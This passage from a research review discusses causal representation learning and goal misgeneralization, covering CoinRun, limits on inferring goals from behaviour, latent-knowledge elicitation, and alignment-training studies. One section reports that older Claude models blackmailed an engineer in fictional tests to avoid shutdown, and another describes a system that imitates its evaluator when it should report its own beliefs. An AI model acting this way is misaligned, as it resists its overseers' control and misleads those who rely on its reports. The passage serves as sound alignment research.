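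One comparison directly tests whether separated variables help. In MountainCar, a task where a car has to get up a hill, the researchers rotated the three variables so that each coordinate mixed all of them. Scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Source of extra information | Separate variables | Rotated variables |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of trying policies | −137 | −145 |
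| 20 questions to the expert | −140 | −165 |

Separation helped, especially when combined with questions to the expert. The method also worked on three Atari games, where it used a β-VAE to extract 30 or 50 coordinates from the images. On two of the games, it matched an agent without the misleading variable. Questions to the expert did not work on Atari, probably because agreeing with the expert does not always lead to a high score.

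Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, change the system's starting state instead of using rewards or questions to the expert. Under their assumptions, the method never removes a variable that influences the expert. They also assume that the variables are already separate. They applied the method to two simple control systems.

In both studies, separation makes the search easier and intervention supplies the missing information. An agent in CoinRun could use the same approach to learn whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the end of the level, but only if it could try levels where the coin is somewhere else and receive the correct reward there.

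### A better world model for the wrong goal

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain how better understanding could make matters worse. An agent might plan with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates the reward those results will bring. Improving the first would probably reduce failures of skill, but if the second is wrong, the improvement would also make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. In CoinRun, a more accurate model of enemies and obstacles would help the agent reach the end of the level more often, but still without the coin.

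This objection is particularly relevant to CRL, whose main promised benefit is a world model that still works after a shift. For example, CSR, the system with an adaptable causal graph, scored well on CoinRun levels with new enemies. This shows that its skill carried over, but not whether it learned the intended goal.

Supporters can reply that separate variables make a goal easier to specify, inspect or ask about. If one coordinate reliably gives the coin's position, a designer can define the reward with it, or change it and see whether the agent's plan changes. An agent that has learned that the coin was always at the end in training can ask which one matters before acting. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar remedy, in which a system keeps every goal that fits its training and defers to people when those goals disagree. They warn that such a system may be too cautious if it requires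 all the goals to agree.

The reply is reasonable, but each of these uses requires further work after the variables are recovered. Inspection can also mislead if it covers the wrong part of the agent. Someone who examined only the critic in CoinRun would have expected the agent to stop at the passable wall.

### Limits on inferring a goal from behaviour

If nobody can inspect the agent's internal variables, its behaviour is the only evidence about its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer from that evidence. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and always chooses the best option according to its internal model.

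Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 0 succeeds in 40% of patients and treatment 1 in 60%. The system then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two internal models fit the training data equally well:

| | Success of treatment 0 | Success of treatment 1 | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
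| Fixed blood pressure, model A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Fixed blood pressure, model B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

An observer who has seen every training decision still cannot predict which treatment the system will choose. Given the system's information, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. Observing the system in more environments narrows such ranges, and knowing the causal structure can too. If the observer knows only that some mechanism will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

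The analysis so far assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. If the system has instead learned a substitute for the intended measure of health, and the observer does not know how the two are related, the observer cannot infer anything from behaviour in training about the system's choices after the shift. If the observer knows that the substitute agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when the intended measure indicates health, the range narrows to between −64 and 82 points. Bellot and colleagues therefore show that an observer needs both a record of the agent's behaviour and an assumption about its goal, as in Richens and Everitt's theorems.

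In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) derive a result about training from the same ambiguity. They ask how developers could train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot check. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes in the training set. A system that reports whether it believes the code is correct gets a perfect score, but so does a system that predicts what the engineer would say. The two give different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

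The theorem covers any training method that does not favour some systems over others when all of them perform optimally in training. If the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, such a method may produce the system that imitates the evaluator. The theorem does not cover methods that favour honest systems, for example by examining their internal workings.

The proof also assumes that the developers and the system share the same variables, which is roughly what CRL would provide if it worked perfectly. The ambiguity remains even under this assumption. A causal representation could still help indirectly, by giving developers something to inspect besides behaviour.

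### Which alignment training carried over

Language models offer another way to break ties, because training can include reasons as well as rewards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older versions of Anthropic's Claude that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the situations were quite different. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

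*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. About 3 million tokens of advice on difficult situations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

One interpretation is that an example of good behaviour alone fits many goals, including narrow ones that apply only to similar scenarios, and that giving the reasons for the behaviour rules some of them out. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide more direct evidence that earlier training can settle such ambiguities. They trained models on documents discussing the principles the models should follow, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with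 different values.

Neither study required recovering causal variables, so both weaken the claim that CRL is necessary for better generalization of goals, though the models may have formed suitable variables by themselves. The evidence also consists only of behaviour in a limited set of tests, and Bellot's results apply to those tests too. A model that never blackmails anyone in a fictional dilemma may have the intended values or different ones that lead to the same choice there.

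### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have trained an agent on variables recovered by a CRL method and then tested whether it pursued the intended goal after a shift like the one in CoinRun. De Haan and colleagues came closest with their Atari experiments, but they used a β-VAE, which is not guaranteed to recover the causal variables, and they were studying imitation of an expert.

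Researchers could test this directly in CoinRun by training three kinds of agent, one on pixels, one on variables from a CRL method and one on the true positions of the coin, the enemies and the end of the level. They would vary the share of training levels with a moved coin from 0 to 10% and record the share each agent needs before it reliably goes for the coin. At 0%, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earn the same reward, so any difference between the agents would come from the preferences built into their training. The agent with the true positions matters most, because if it needs as many varied levels as the agent trained on pixels, better recovery of those variables is unlikely to help.
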